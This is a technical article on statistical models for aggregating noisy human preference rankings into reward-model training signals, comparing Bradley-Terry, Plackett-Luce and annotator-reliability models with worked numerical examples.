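# Aggregating noisy human preference rankings for reward models: alternatives to Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce

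## Preference rankings and the standard models that aggregate them

A preference label records which of two or more responses a person judged better. Developers of language models collect many such labels because people can compare two answers more easily than they can write an ideal one. The labels are noisy because annotators misread, get tired, apply the instructions differently and sometimes want different things. To turn the labels into a training signal, developers fit a statistical model that gives each response a number, its reward, and treats each label as noisy evidence about the differences between rewards.

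Nearly all of this aggregation uses the Bradley-Terry model for pairs or the Plackett-Luce model for longer rankings. Both are decades older than language models. In their usual form, neither accounts for some annotators being more careful than others, and the usual way of fitting them gives a single best estimate without a measure of its uncertainty.

### From labels to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard procedure for using human labels to change a language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that much later work follows. The team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. First, the contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Second, the contractors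 ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, and the team used these rankings to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts the reward of a response to a prompt, including responses nobody has labelled. Third, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its responses scored higher on the reward model.

The reward model is usually a language model with its final output layer removed and a small component added that outputs a single number, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain in a survey for statisticians. They write the objective of the last step as

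$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the language model under training (the "policy") and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model from the first step. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy's responses drift away from those of the reference model. It is there because the reward model has errors, and an optimiser that looks for high reward will find them. A mistake in the aggregation of labels therefore does more than blur the result: training can push the language model towards whatever the mistake happens to favour.

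### The two likelihoods

Under the Bradley-Terry model the probability that response A beats response B depends only on the reward gap:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. To train a reward model, developers minimise the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

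over all labelled pairs, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the other. If the current gap is 2 and the label agrees with it, the loss is 0.13. If the label contradicts it, the loss is 2.13 and the correction to the rewards is about seven times as strong. A careless label thus does most damage where the two responses differ most.

In the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models, preference probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so the zero point is a convention. Ouyang et al. shifted the scale so that the example answers written by their contractors had an average reward of 0.

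The Plackett-Luce model extends the idea to a ranking of $K$ responses. The annotator picks the best response from the whole set, then the best of those that remain, and so on, each time with probability proportional to the exponential of the reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(y_j)}}.$$

With two responses the second factor is $e^{r(y_2)}/e^{r(y_2)} = 1$. What remains is $e^{r(y_1)}/(e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)})$, which is Bradley-Terry.

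Take three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. A comes first with probability 7.39/11.11 = 0.665. B then beats C with probability 2.72/3.72 = 0.731. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486, or about 0.49. The same steps give the other five orders:

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 |
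| A, C, B | 0.179 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 |

Even when the items have a clear order of merit, more than half of annotators would return a different ranking. The probabilities in the three rows where A ranks above B add up to 0.731, exactly the Bradley-Terry probability for a gap of 1. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model*, call this property internal consistency: the probabilities for a subset of the items are the same whether annotators rank the subset alone or as part of a larger set.

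### Breaking a ranking into pairs

Many developers who collect rankings list every pair that a ranking implies and train on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, instead of using the Plackett-Luce formula. A ranking of $K$ responses gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes both training on pairs and using the Plackett-Luce formula as current practice.

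The pairs from one ranking are not independent, because if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C. Bradley-Terry applied to three independent pairs allows cycles such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can produce. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, it gives these cycles a total probability of about 13%. The dependence also causes problems in training. When Ouyang's team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, as a single training example.

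Breaking full rankings into pairs makes the reward estimates only modestly less precise. Han and Xu prove that if the Plackett-Luce model is true, the estimate from broken pairs still converges to the right rewards as data accumulate. In effect, the method chooses rewards so that each item's expected rank equals its average observed rank. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, reach the same conclusion for reward models that are linear in known features, and show that the broken-pair estimate has the larger variance in large samples. The size of the difference depends on the rewards. When many annotators rank the same responses and all the responses are equally good, the formulas give about 6% more variance for rankings of four and 14% more for rankings of nine.

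Unlike full rankings, partial rankings give only part of an order, such as which response an annotator would put third. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) reports that extracting all the pairs implied by partial rankings and weighting them equally can leave an error that even infinite data do not remove, and *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) makes the same distinction between full and partial orders. A cautious analyst can keep only pairs that share no item, as *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) does for its hypothesis tests. Such pairs are independent under Plackett-Luce, but a ranking of nine items then yields 4 pairs instead of 36.

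Experiments have not settled which loss trains better reward models. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) compared the two on simulated robot-arm tasks, using an AI model's rankings of three to five images. In each of three tasks, Plackett-Luce was competitive with or better than the alternatives for at least one ranking size. This is a lenient test because it judges Plackett-Luce by its best result across three ranking sizes. They also cite conflicting earlier work. One group found that breaking rankings into pairs was more efficient and worked better in practice, while another proved that Plackett-Luce is less fragile when preferences are nearly certain. The robot experiments did not use human annotators or text.

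### What the standard models take for granted

Both likelihoods contain a single function $r(x,y)$, so they model everyone's labels as coming from one shared reward. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) objects that pooling judgements this way treats legitimate disagreement as measurement error. There is evidence for the objection. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines samples of disputed comparisons from two datasets and traces many of them to differences over length, format, personal taste, and whether or how a model should refuse a request. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that its reward models tended to pick up spurious cues, such as text formatting, when trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences.

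When annotators' tastes differ, the pooled reward is a compromise that can favor one response over another that most annotators prefer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) relies on an earlier result that standard RLHF behaves like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose three of five annotators rank the responses B, R, G and the other two rank them R, G, B. B beats R by three to two, but R wins 70% of its comparisons overall and B only 60%, so a Bradley-Terry fit to all the pairs gives R the higher reward. Without G, B would get the higher reward.

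These formulas also have no term for who gave the label. Under them, at a reward gap of 1, every annotator has a 73% chance of picking the better response, whether they are an expert or rushing through the task to get paid. Likelihoods with a separate term for each annotator relax this assumption.

Analysts compute the likelihood of a dataset by multiplying the probabilities of its individual labels, which is correct only if the labeling errors are independent given the rewards. Pairs from one ranking violate this assumption, as noted above, and so do labels from annotators who share a bias. If most annotators mistake length for thoroughness, their errors favor longer answers and do not cancel out, so collecting more labels only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

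Lastly, Plackett-Luce assumes that the odds of choosing response A over response B are $e^{r_A - r_B}$, whatever other responses the annotator sees. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. (The voting-rule property of the same name, which the B, R, G example violates, concerns the group's final order rather than the odds of a choice.) Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, show why the assumption fails for text. Suppose people pick the best guess at someone's favourite pet, and "dog" and "cat" are equally popular. If "feline" is added to the list, cat lovers split between two words for the same thing, so "dog" should keep its half. But Plackett-Luce, which uses a logit model at each step, gives each word a third if the three rewards are equal.

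The mistake can reverse a preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another, and each query offers two responses of the first kind and one of the second. If the majority splits evenly between its two responses, each gets 30% of the choices, while the minority's response gets 40%. A reward model fitted to these choices gives the minority's response the highest reward, and the policy learns to produce it.

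Xu and colleagues reproduced the effect with a real reward model. They used one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and GPT-4 stood in for the annotators. Its instructions led it to choose GPT-4's more informative answers about 70% of the time and GPT-3.5's terser ones otherwise. When trained on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test cases. When trained on choices from sets of four, three of them written by GPT-4, it did so in below 50%. The experiment used one prompt and no human annotators, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be elsewhere, but the mechanism is arithmetic, since splitting 70% of the choices among three GPT-4 answers leaves each with less than the 30% that goes to the GPT-3.5 answer.

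This result depends on the annotators naming only a favourite. If the 60/40 population instead ranks all three responses, using a coin toss to order those it is indifferent between, the Plackett-Luce fit puts the majority's responses ahead by a reward gap of 0.69. Splitting the rankings into pairs and fitting Bradley-Terry gives a gap of 0.41, which matches the 60:40 split exactly. Splitting rankings loses information if Plackett-Luce is true, but it helps if Plackett-Luce is false in this way.

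### How often annotators agree

If two annotators each independently pick the better response with probability $p$, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Annotators who guess at random agree half the time. If every comparison is equally hard, an agreement rate of 73% corresponds to $p$ of about 0.84, or a reward gap of about 1.65 under Bradley-Terry.

Rates near that figure are common. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the contractors who made their training data and 77.3% among a separate group. More recent rates vary more widely, and the task seems to matter more than the year. *TaP* (2025) found close to 80% agreement on 300 sampled prompts. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, agreement among three annotators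 averaged 57.6%, and one pair agreed just 49.1% of the time.

Raw agreement also has to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa does this by rescaling agreement so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For a balanced choice between two responses, 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.46. Kappas for the AttuneBench pairs ranged from -0.02 to 0.23. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checking test materials agreed on 97.75% of items for one question, but their kappa was -0.010. Nearly every item passed, so two people passing items at random at the same rates would have agreed about as often.

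Filtering raises measured agreement. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.701, with PhD students as annotators, written criteria for every comparison, and the 15% of samples without a consensus removed. This is good agreement on the remaining samples, but it is weak evidence about the comparisons that will be hard for a reward model.

People do not fully agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their own judgements after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the overall figure could be off by ten points. Still, it suggests that a good part of the disagreement between annotators comes from inconsistency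 rather than different values. Bradley-Terry also predicts the lower rate for slight preferences, since labels are less stable when the reward gap is small. An annotator who happens to receive more of these close comparisons will therefore look less reliable than they are.

Having several annotators label the same comparison helps somewhat. In the summarisation project, the majority vote of three annotators matched the researchers' labels 77% of the time, compared with 72% for single annotators. But a majority vote gives careless and careful annotators equal weight.

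### Point estimates and posteriors

Weighting annotators by reliability requires estimating their reliability, often from very little data. Suppose an annotator has labelled ten comparisons that have trusted answers and got seven right. The obvious estimate of their accuracy $\theta$ is 0.7. Getting 70 right out of 100 would give the same estimate, but that estimate would deserve more trust because it rests on more data.

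Bayesian statistics keeps the difference. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over $\theta$ before any labels come in; a simple choice treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The likelihood is the probability of the observed labels for each possible $\theta$, here proportional to $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$. Multiply the two, rescale so that the total is 1, and the result is the posterior, the distribution over $\theta$ once the labels are in:

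$$p(\theta \mid \text{7 of 10}) \;\propto\; \theta^{7}(1-\theta)^{3}.$$

The posterior for $\theta$ has a mean of 0.67 and a central 95% credible interval of 0.39 to 0.89, which means that, given the prior and the model, $\theta$ lies in that range with probability 0.95. There is an 11% chance that the annotator is no better than a coin flip. With 70 right out of 100, the interval narrows to roughly 0.60 to 0.78 and that chance falls almost to zero. The prior matters most when data are scarce. For example, if earlier annotators had typically scored around 75%, a prior centred there and given the weight of twenty earlier labels would raise the mean for seven out of ten to 0.73.

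Reward estimates also need a measure of uncertainty. Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies*, note that the classic Bradley-Terry fit gives only a point estimate. They describe a Bayesian version with a normal prior on the rewards and intervals computed from random draws. They rank a fixed list of 14 recommendation algorithms, which is far easier to handle than the unlimited range of responses a language model can write.

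For language models, relying on a point estimate of the reward can cause problems in the last step of RLHF, when the policy is optimised. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which a policy that maximises the best-fitting reward stays at least 0.1 short of the best achievable reward on average, however many labels it has, because it favours responses whose high estimated reward is based on little data. If the policy instead penalises responses that the data cover poorly, the gap closes as the number of labels grows. The proof assumes linear rewards and data that cover the good responses, but penalising poorly covered responses requires some measure of uncertainty in any setting.

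That measure has to come from the right likelihood. If one ranking of nine responses is split into thirty-six pairs and these are entered as independent labels, the posterior is far too narrow. For nine equally good responses, the true variance is 3.3 times the variance calculated this way, so the credible interval is only a little over half as wide as it should be.

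## Choosing how to model an annotator's reliability

An analyst can give each annotator a separate reliability parameter and estimate it together with the rewards. This parameter can enter the Bradley-Terry formula in several places, and the choice of place implies an assumption about how annotators make mistakes. They may report the opposite of what they think, answer without looking, or look carefully and still judge imprecisely.

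### Three likelihoods for one label

If A is the better response, the reward gap $\Delta = r_A - r_B$ is positive, and the Bradley-Terry probability of a correct label is $\sigma(\Delta)$.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced a model now called Crowd-BT for combining the comparisons of paid online workers. Annotator $s$ has a parameter $\eta_s$ between 0 and 1:

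$$P_s(A \succ B) = \eta_s\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-\eta_s)\,\sigma(-\Delta).$$

The annotator reports a Bradley-Terry judgement with probability $\eta_s$ and its opposite with probability $1-\eta_s$. The model reduces to Bradley-Terry at $\eta_s = 1$. At $\eta_s = 1/2$, both answers are equally likely regardless of the difference in scores, and at $\eta_s = 0$ the annotator reverses every judgement.

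In the model called BBQ, Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, replace reversal with guessing. With probability $q_s$ the annotator makes a Bradley-Terry judgement and otherwise tosses a fair coin:

$$P_s(A \succ B) = q_s\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-q_s)\,\tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad 0 \le q_s \le 1.$$

The scaling model puts the reliability parameter inside the logistic function:

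$$P_s(A \succ B) = \sigma(\beta_s \Delta).$$

In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give each annotator a reliability $\beta_s$ that runs from 1 (Bradley-Terry) through 0 (random) to -1 (reversed). An annotator with $\beta_s = 0.5$ behaves as if every reward gap were half its real size. They call the model Boltzmann-rational, which means that people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of $\beta$ times its reward. The same formula appeared in 2020 as the heterogeneous Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

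Reversal and guessing differ less than their descriptions suggest. Because $\sigma(-\Delta) = 1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, the reversal formula can be rearranged:

$$\eta\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-\eta)\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big) = (2\eta-1)\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-\eta).$$

This is the guessing formula with $q = 2\eta - 1$. Someone who reverses 10% of their judgements and someone who guesses on 20% of comparisons produce labels with the same probabilities, so they cannot be distinguished with any amount of data. The models differ only when $\eta < \tfrac12$, where $q$ would have to be negative, which BBQ does not allow.

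### Errors on easy comparisons

On close comparisons the scaling model looks like the other two as well. When $\Delta$ is small, all three probabilities are roughly $\tfrac12 + c\,\Delta/4$, where $c$ is $2\eta-1$, $q$ or $\beta$. They separate as the gap grows. These are the probabilities of a correct label:

| Model | Gap 2 | Gap 6 | Limit for very large gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal, η = 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
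| Guessing, q = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Scaling, β = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.88 | 0.998 | 1.00 |

At a gap of 2, the reversing annotator and the scaled one are indistinguishable. At a gap of 6, the reversing annotator gets one in five comparisons wrong and the scaled annotator one in twenty, while a Bradley-Terry annotator errs about once in 400.

The choice depends on where the errors come from. Reversal or guessing models suit people who click through without reading, because they make mistakes on easy pairs as often as on hard ones. Scaling models suit people who read everything but lack the knowledge to separate two decent answers, because they make most of their mistakes on close pairs. A large workforce probably contains both kinds. An analyst with plenty of labels can combine the models using $q\,\sigma(\beta\Delta) + (1-q)/2$, but must then estimate both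 $q$ and $\beta$ for each person. For ranking a fixed list of items, the choice may matter little, since Shejole and colleagues found that the reversal and scaling models performed about equally well on two real datasets.

The choice of model matters more for how much damage one wrong label can do. Under guessing with $q = 0.8$, the probability of a wrong label never falls below 0.1, so its loss (minus the logarithm of that probability) never exceeds 2.30. Under reversal with $\eta = 0.8$, the loss never exceeds 1.61. Under the scaling model, the loss has no upper limit. With $\beta = 0.5$, it is 1.31 at a gap of 2 and 3.05 at a gap of 6, and it then grows by about 0.5 for each further unit of gap.

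The algorithm that Aczel and colleagues use to fit BBQ makes the mechanism visible. It weights each label by the probability that it was a real judgement and not a guess, given the current estimates:

$$\gamma = \frac{q\,p}{q\,p + (1-q)\tfrac12},$$

where $p$ is the Bradley-Terry probability of the observed label. With $q = 0.8$, a correct label at a gap of 2 gets a weight of 0.88 and a wrong one 0.49. A wrong label at a gap of 6 gets 0.02, so it hardly moves the rewards. Under scaling with $\beta = 0.5$, the same wrong label pulls on the rewards harder at a gap of 6 than at a gap of 2 (with a force of 0.48 against 0.37).

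This protection against accidental clicks also makes a wrong estimate of the gap harder to correct, because the fit gives almost no weight to the labels that contradict it. A poor early estimate can therefore persist longer under reversal or guessing than under scaling.

### Annotators who do worse than chance

An annotator who thought the task was to pick the *worse* response still provides useful labels. Once flipped, labels from an annotator with $\eta = 0.1$ carry as much information as those from an annotator with $\eta = 0.9$. The reversal model flips them automatically, and so does scaling with a negative $\beta$. BBQ uses the guessing model, in which $q$ cannot fall below 0, the value at which an annotator's labels have no influence, so it can ignore reversed labels but cannot learn from them.

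Aczel and colleagues found such annotators in a study of compressed images. Among 62 annotators who had not passed the usual tests of eyesight and screen quality, some agreed with the final ranking on fewer than half of their comparisons, and the model gave them low values of $q$. With few labels, though, the model cannot fully ignore an annotator. The prior in their main experiments acts like ten earlier labels, nine of which were real judgements. These annotators gave about 33 labels each, so even if none of the 33 looked like a real judgement, the estimate of $q$ would still be $9/43$, or 0.21.

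There is a case for ignoring annotators who usually disagree with the consensus instead of reversing their labels. Someone who tosses a coin on 33 comparisons will match the consensus on 13 or fewer about 15% of the time. In a workforce with many careless people, several will appear to rank in reverse by chance, and a model that permits negative reliability will partly invert labels that contain no information. Inverting is also wrong for an annotator who understood the task but has minority tastes. Reversal helps mainly when each annotator has given many labels, or when the analyst has independent reason to suspect misread instructions or sabotage.

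### Biases that point one way

All three likelihoods treat errors as unrelated to what was on the screen, but real errors often lean one way. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for detecting annotators who favour one side of the screen. In a dataset where annotators judged which of two people was older, the method flagged 17 annotators. One had clicked left all 63 times, and another had clicked right all 30 times. Most were less extreme, such as one with 191 left clicks and 9 right clicks, and another with 213 left and 66 right.

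Crowd-BT handles such people badly. If the better item appears on each side equally often, someone who always clicks left is right half the time, so their $\eta$ ends up near one half and their labels drop out of the fit. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, make this criticism and propose FactorBT, which replaces the fair coin of the guessing model with a biased one:

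$$P_s(A \succ B) = q_s\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-q_s)\,\sigma(b_s \cdot x).$$

Here $x$ is a list of features that should not affect the answer. One entry might be +1 if A is on the left and -1 if it is on the right. Another might record which response has a more colourful background. The weights $b_s$ measure how strongly annotator $s$ reacts to each feature. The formula reduces to guessing when $b_s = 0$.

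An annotator with $q = 0.6$ and $b = 3$ picks the left side 95% of the time when not judging properly. At a gap of 2, this annotator picks the better response with probability 0.91 if it is on the left and 0.55 if it is on the right. The average is 0.73, the same as for the reversing annotator with $\eta = 0.8$, so a model that ignores position cannot distinguish the two. But this annotator's clicks on the right are more informative than those on the left. A click on the right is six times as likely when the right-hand response is better than when it is worse, while a click on the left is only twice as likely when the left-hand response is better. FactorBT uses this difference, but it needs a record of where each response appeared.

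Xu and colleagues instead add the bias to the score difference. In logistic form, the probability of choosing the better response when it is on the left would be $\sigma(\Delta + \gamma_s)$. The bias then matters most when the annotator is undecided. With $\gamma = 1$, they pick the left response 73% of the time at a gap of 0, but at a gap of 4 they pick the better response at least 95% of the time, whichever side it is on. This model suits annotators who fall back on a favourite side when tired or confused, whereas FactorBT suits those who don't look at the responses. The method also flags biased annotators and limits the expected share of those flagged who are unbiased. In simulations with 50 biased annotators among 150 and a target of 10% for that share, it found at least 48 of the 50 on average, and 10 to 13% of those flagged were unbiased.

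A bias can also attach to a kind of response. BARP, a 2024 model that Shejole and colleagues review, gives each annotator a parameter $\theta_s$ for their leaning towards a group of items:

$$P_s(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\Delta + \theta_s(\delta_A - \delta_B)\big),$$

where $\delta$ is 1 for items in the group and 0 for the rest. The bias cancels when both items belong to the group or neither does. For language models the group might be long answers. BARP has no parameter for carelessness, so a random clicker counts as much as an expert.

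BARP cannot distinguish between all annotators favouring long answers by the same amount and long answers being better. Adding 1 to every $\theta_s$ and subtracting 1 from the reward of every long answer changes no probability, so the analyst can estimate how much more one annotator favours length than another, but not the average bias. FactorBT avoids this problem for screen position because the analyst can place responses left and right at random, whereas randomising a response's length would change the response itself.

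### Reliability that varies with the question

If we model reliability as a single number per annotator, we assume that each person is equally reliable on every topic. A nurse may judge medical answers well but guess on prompts about tax law.

*Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2018) starts from a model in which each annotator flips the true order of a pair with a fixed probability, then lets that probability vary by pair. It predicts the true order partly from measured attributes of the items, so labels on similar pairs help when a pair has few labels of its own. The basic model matches the reversal likelihood for a single label, but differs when several people label the same pair, because it assumes each pair has one true order and so annotators who never flip always agree. Under Crowd-BT, five perfect annotators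 who compare two equally good responses all agree only one time in sixteen. Because the flipping model treats every disagreement as an error by at least one annotator, it suits questions of fact better than questions of taste.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) applies the idea to preference models for language models. It adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula for how closely an annotator's feedback is expected to match their true preferences, given their knowledge and judgement. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to features such as factual accuracy than existing methods did. This is the right kind of test for RLHF, but one favourable setting doesn't show how the adjustment performs when the analyst misjudges what annotators know.

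Estimating a separate reliability for each annotator on each topic takes a lot of data. With 200 annotators and ten topics there are 2,000 reliabilities, and if each annotator gives 50 labels, there is an average of only five labels for each. The analyst has to assume that an annotator's reliabilities on different topics are related, for instance by using a prior that pulls them towards that person's average. If the model multiplies the reward gap by reliability, the labels depend only on the product, so low reliability can't be distinguished from a small gap. For example, if everyone's labels are close to 50/50 on tax prompts, either the responses are equally good or none of the annotators knows tax law. Having a tax lawyer label a sample of the pairs could show which is true.

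### What the labels cannot determine

It may seem odd that reliability can be estimated at all when nobody knows the right answers. The information comes from patterns of agreement. Suppose three annotators label the same pairs, all equally hard, and make independent errors. Let $c$ be the amount by which an annotator's rate of correct answers exceeds their rate of wrong ones, so that someone who is right 90% of the time has $c = 0.8$. Two annotators then agree with probability $(1 + c_1 c_2)/2$. If A and B agree on 74% of pairs, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%, the products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. It follows that

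$$c_A^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.16}{0.12} = 0.64,$$

so $c_A$ is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 60% for C. With only two annotators there would be one product and no way to split it. If annotators copy one another, the method fails because it takes their agreement for accuracy.

The equation has a second solution, $c_A = -0.8$, because the pattern of agreement would be identical if all three annotators were wrong exactly as often as they now seem right. The ranking models have the same ambiguity, since the labels fit a ranking and its reverse equally well. Changing the sign of every reward and every $\beta$ leaves each $\beta_s\Delta$ unchanged. In the reversal model, the same happens if we change the sign of every reward and replace every $\eta$ with $1-\eta$. BBQ avoids the ambiguity only by assuming that no annotator is reversed, so if most were, it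 would return the ranking in reverse order.

A prior on $\beta$ does not necessarily determine its sign. Shejole and colleagues use one centred on 0, which favours neither sign. They normally start the search with every $\beta$ at 0.8, but report that starting at -0.8 performs equally well, and attribute this to the symmetry. With symmetry alone, the negative start would reverse the final ranking, so some further rule must have fixed the sign in those runs. The usual rule is to assume that annotators are right more often than wrong on average, and to flip the solution if it comes out otherwise. This is reasonable for most workforces, but it cannot be confirmed from the labels.

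Two further ambiguities are harmless once the analyst picks a convention. The zero point of the rewards is arbitrary, as it is under Bradley-Terry. Under scaling, their unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every reward and halving every $\beta$ leaves the ranking probabilities unchanged. Shejole and colleagues therefore centre the rewards on zero, set their root-mean-square size to 1 and rescale the $\beta$s to match. Only the ratios between annotators' $\beta$s are meaningful, so a $\beta$ of 1 doesn't indicate a fixed level of care. The scale of the rewards still needs checking before RLHF, because doubling them has the same effect as halving the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

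Modeling reversal or guessing fixes the scale in principle, because as the gap grows, the probability of a correct label levels off at a limit below 1 that depends on the annotator. But estimating that limit requires pairs with large gaps. On close pairs, different combinations of $q$ and gap are hard to tell apart. For example, an annotator with $q = 0.8$ picks the better response 60% of the time at a gap of 0.5, and one with $q = 0.4$ does so 59% of the time at a gap of 1.

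### The data this calls for

Every label needs an annotator identifier that stays the same across sessions. Without identifiers, an analyst can estimate at most one error rate for all annotators. Modeling bias also requires a record of the screen layout and any other feature suspected of biasing the labels.

Annotator reliability can be estimated only when several people label the same pair or when something else links the pairs, such as the item attributes that Gupta and Narayanan use or a reward model shared across prompts. Many preference datasets have two responses per prompt and one label per pair. If each pair also has its own freely estimated reward gap, the model can fit every label with a gap in the same direction, and all annotators appear perfectly reliable.

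The comparisons must also form a connected graph, in which a chain of compared pairs links any item to any other. Shejole and colleagues show that if the graph is connected, each reward update in their algorithm has a unique solution when the reliabilities are held fixed. Responses to different prompts are normally never compared, so preference data for language models form a separate group for each prompt. The zero point can differ between prompts without causing problems, but the scale of the rewards carries over from one prompt to another only through annotators who worked on both. If one team labels the medical prompts and another the coding prompts, each half of the data has its own scale and its own sign ambiguity. Having annotators label both kinds of prompt prevents this.

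How many labels each annotator must give depends on how finely the analyst wants to tell annotators apart. Under scaling, with the rewards known exactly and every comparison at the most informative gap, the standard error of $\beta$ for an annotator with $\beta = 1$ is $1.5/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ labels. That is 0.48 for ten labels, 0.24 for forty and 0.08 for four hundred. Real estimates are less precise because the rewards are uncertain too. The datasets in published tests are mostly at the low end:

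| Dataset | Task | Annotators | Labels per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | Reading difficulty | 624 | 19 |
| IHQ | Compressed images | 112 | 36 |
| MT-Bench | Chatbot answers | 65 | 52 |
| HUMAINE | Chatbot answers | 1,977 | 53 |
| FaceAge | Which face is older | 4,091 | 61 |
| WD | Compressed images | 5 | 3,332 |

With 19 labels, an annotator with $\beta = 1$ is hard to distinguish from one with $\beta = 0.5$, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior, and published priors differ. Shejole and colleagues use a prior that pulls a new annotator's reliability towards 0, so the annotator is treated as unreliable until their labels show otherwise. Aczel and colleagues use a prior with a mean of 0.83 and so trust new annotators until their labels give reason not to.

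When there are too few labels, adding reliability parameters can make the ranking worse. Shejole and colleagues simulated 500 annotators who compared 100 items, with between 2,000 and 100,000 labels in total. Plain Bradley-Terry did badly at every size when some annotators gave reversed answers. When the worst annotators only answered at random, it ranked the items better than the reliability models as long as labels were scarce. Aczel and colleagues likewise found that BBQ needs several annotators with many labels each before it outperforms a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model without reliability parameters. Theory offers little guidance on how many labels are enough. The convergence proof of Shejole and colleagues requires labels in proportion to the number of annotators times the number of items, which for FaceAge would be 37 million multiplied by an unknown constant, yet the model fits FaceAge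 without trouble using its 250,249 labels.

A dataset meant to measure both rewards and annotator reliability needs some easy comparisons. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) recommends comparisons whose outcome is close to even, because these give the most information about the rewards. In its simulations with 100 items, a scheme built on this principle used fewer than 2,500 comparisons, and Bradley-Terry with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to beat it. But the simulated annotators were all equally reliable. When the reward gap is 0, every annotator has a 50% chance of choosing either item, so the comparison gives no information about reliability. The most informative gap for measuring reliability is about 2.4 under scaling, for an annotator with $\beta = 1$, while under guessing it is best to use pairs with an obvious winner.

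Gold questions, which are comparisons with a trusted answer, supply this kind of data directly. They settle the sign, give a first estimate for new annotators, and put separate teams on a common scale if both answer the same questions. According to Shejole and colleagues, Crowd-BT relied on gold questions for its starting values; they object that such questions cost money and are not always available. The difficulty of the questions also has to suit the kind of error, because easy questions catch annotators who are not reading but miss those who read and cannot judge small differences. On a test of twenty gold questions, each with a gap of 6, an annotator with $\eta = 0.8$ has a 1% chance of answering all of them correctly, while an annotator with $\beta = 0.5$ has a 38% chance.

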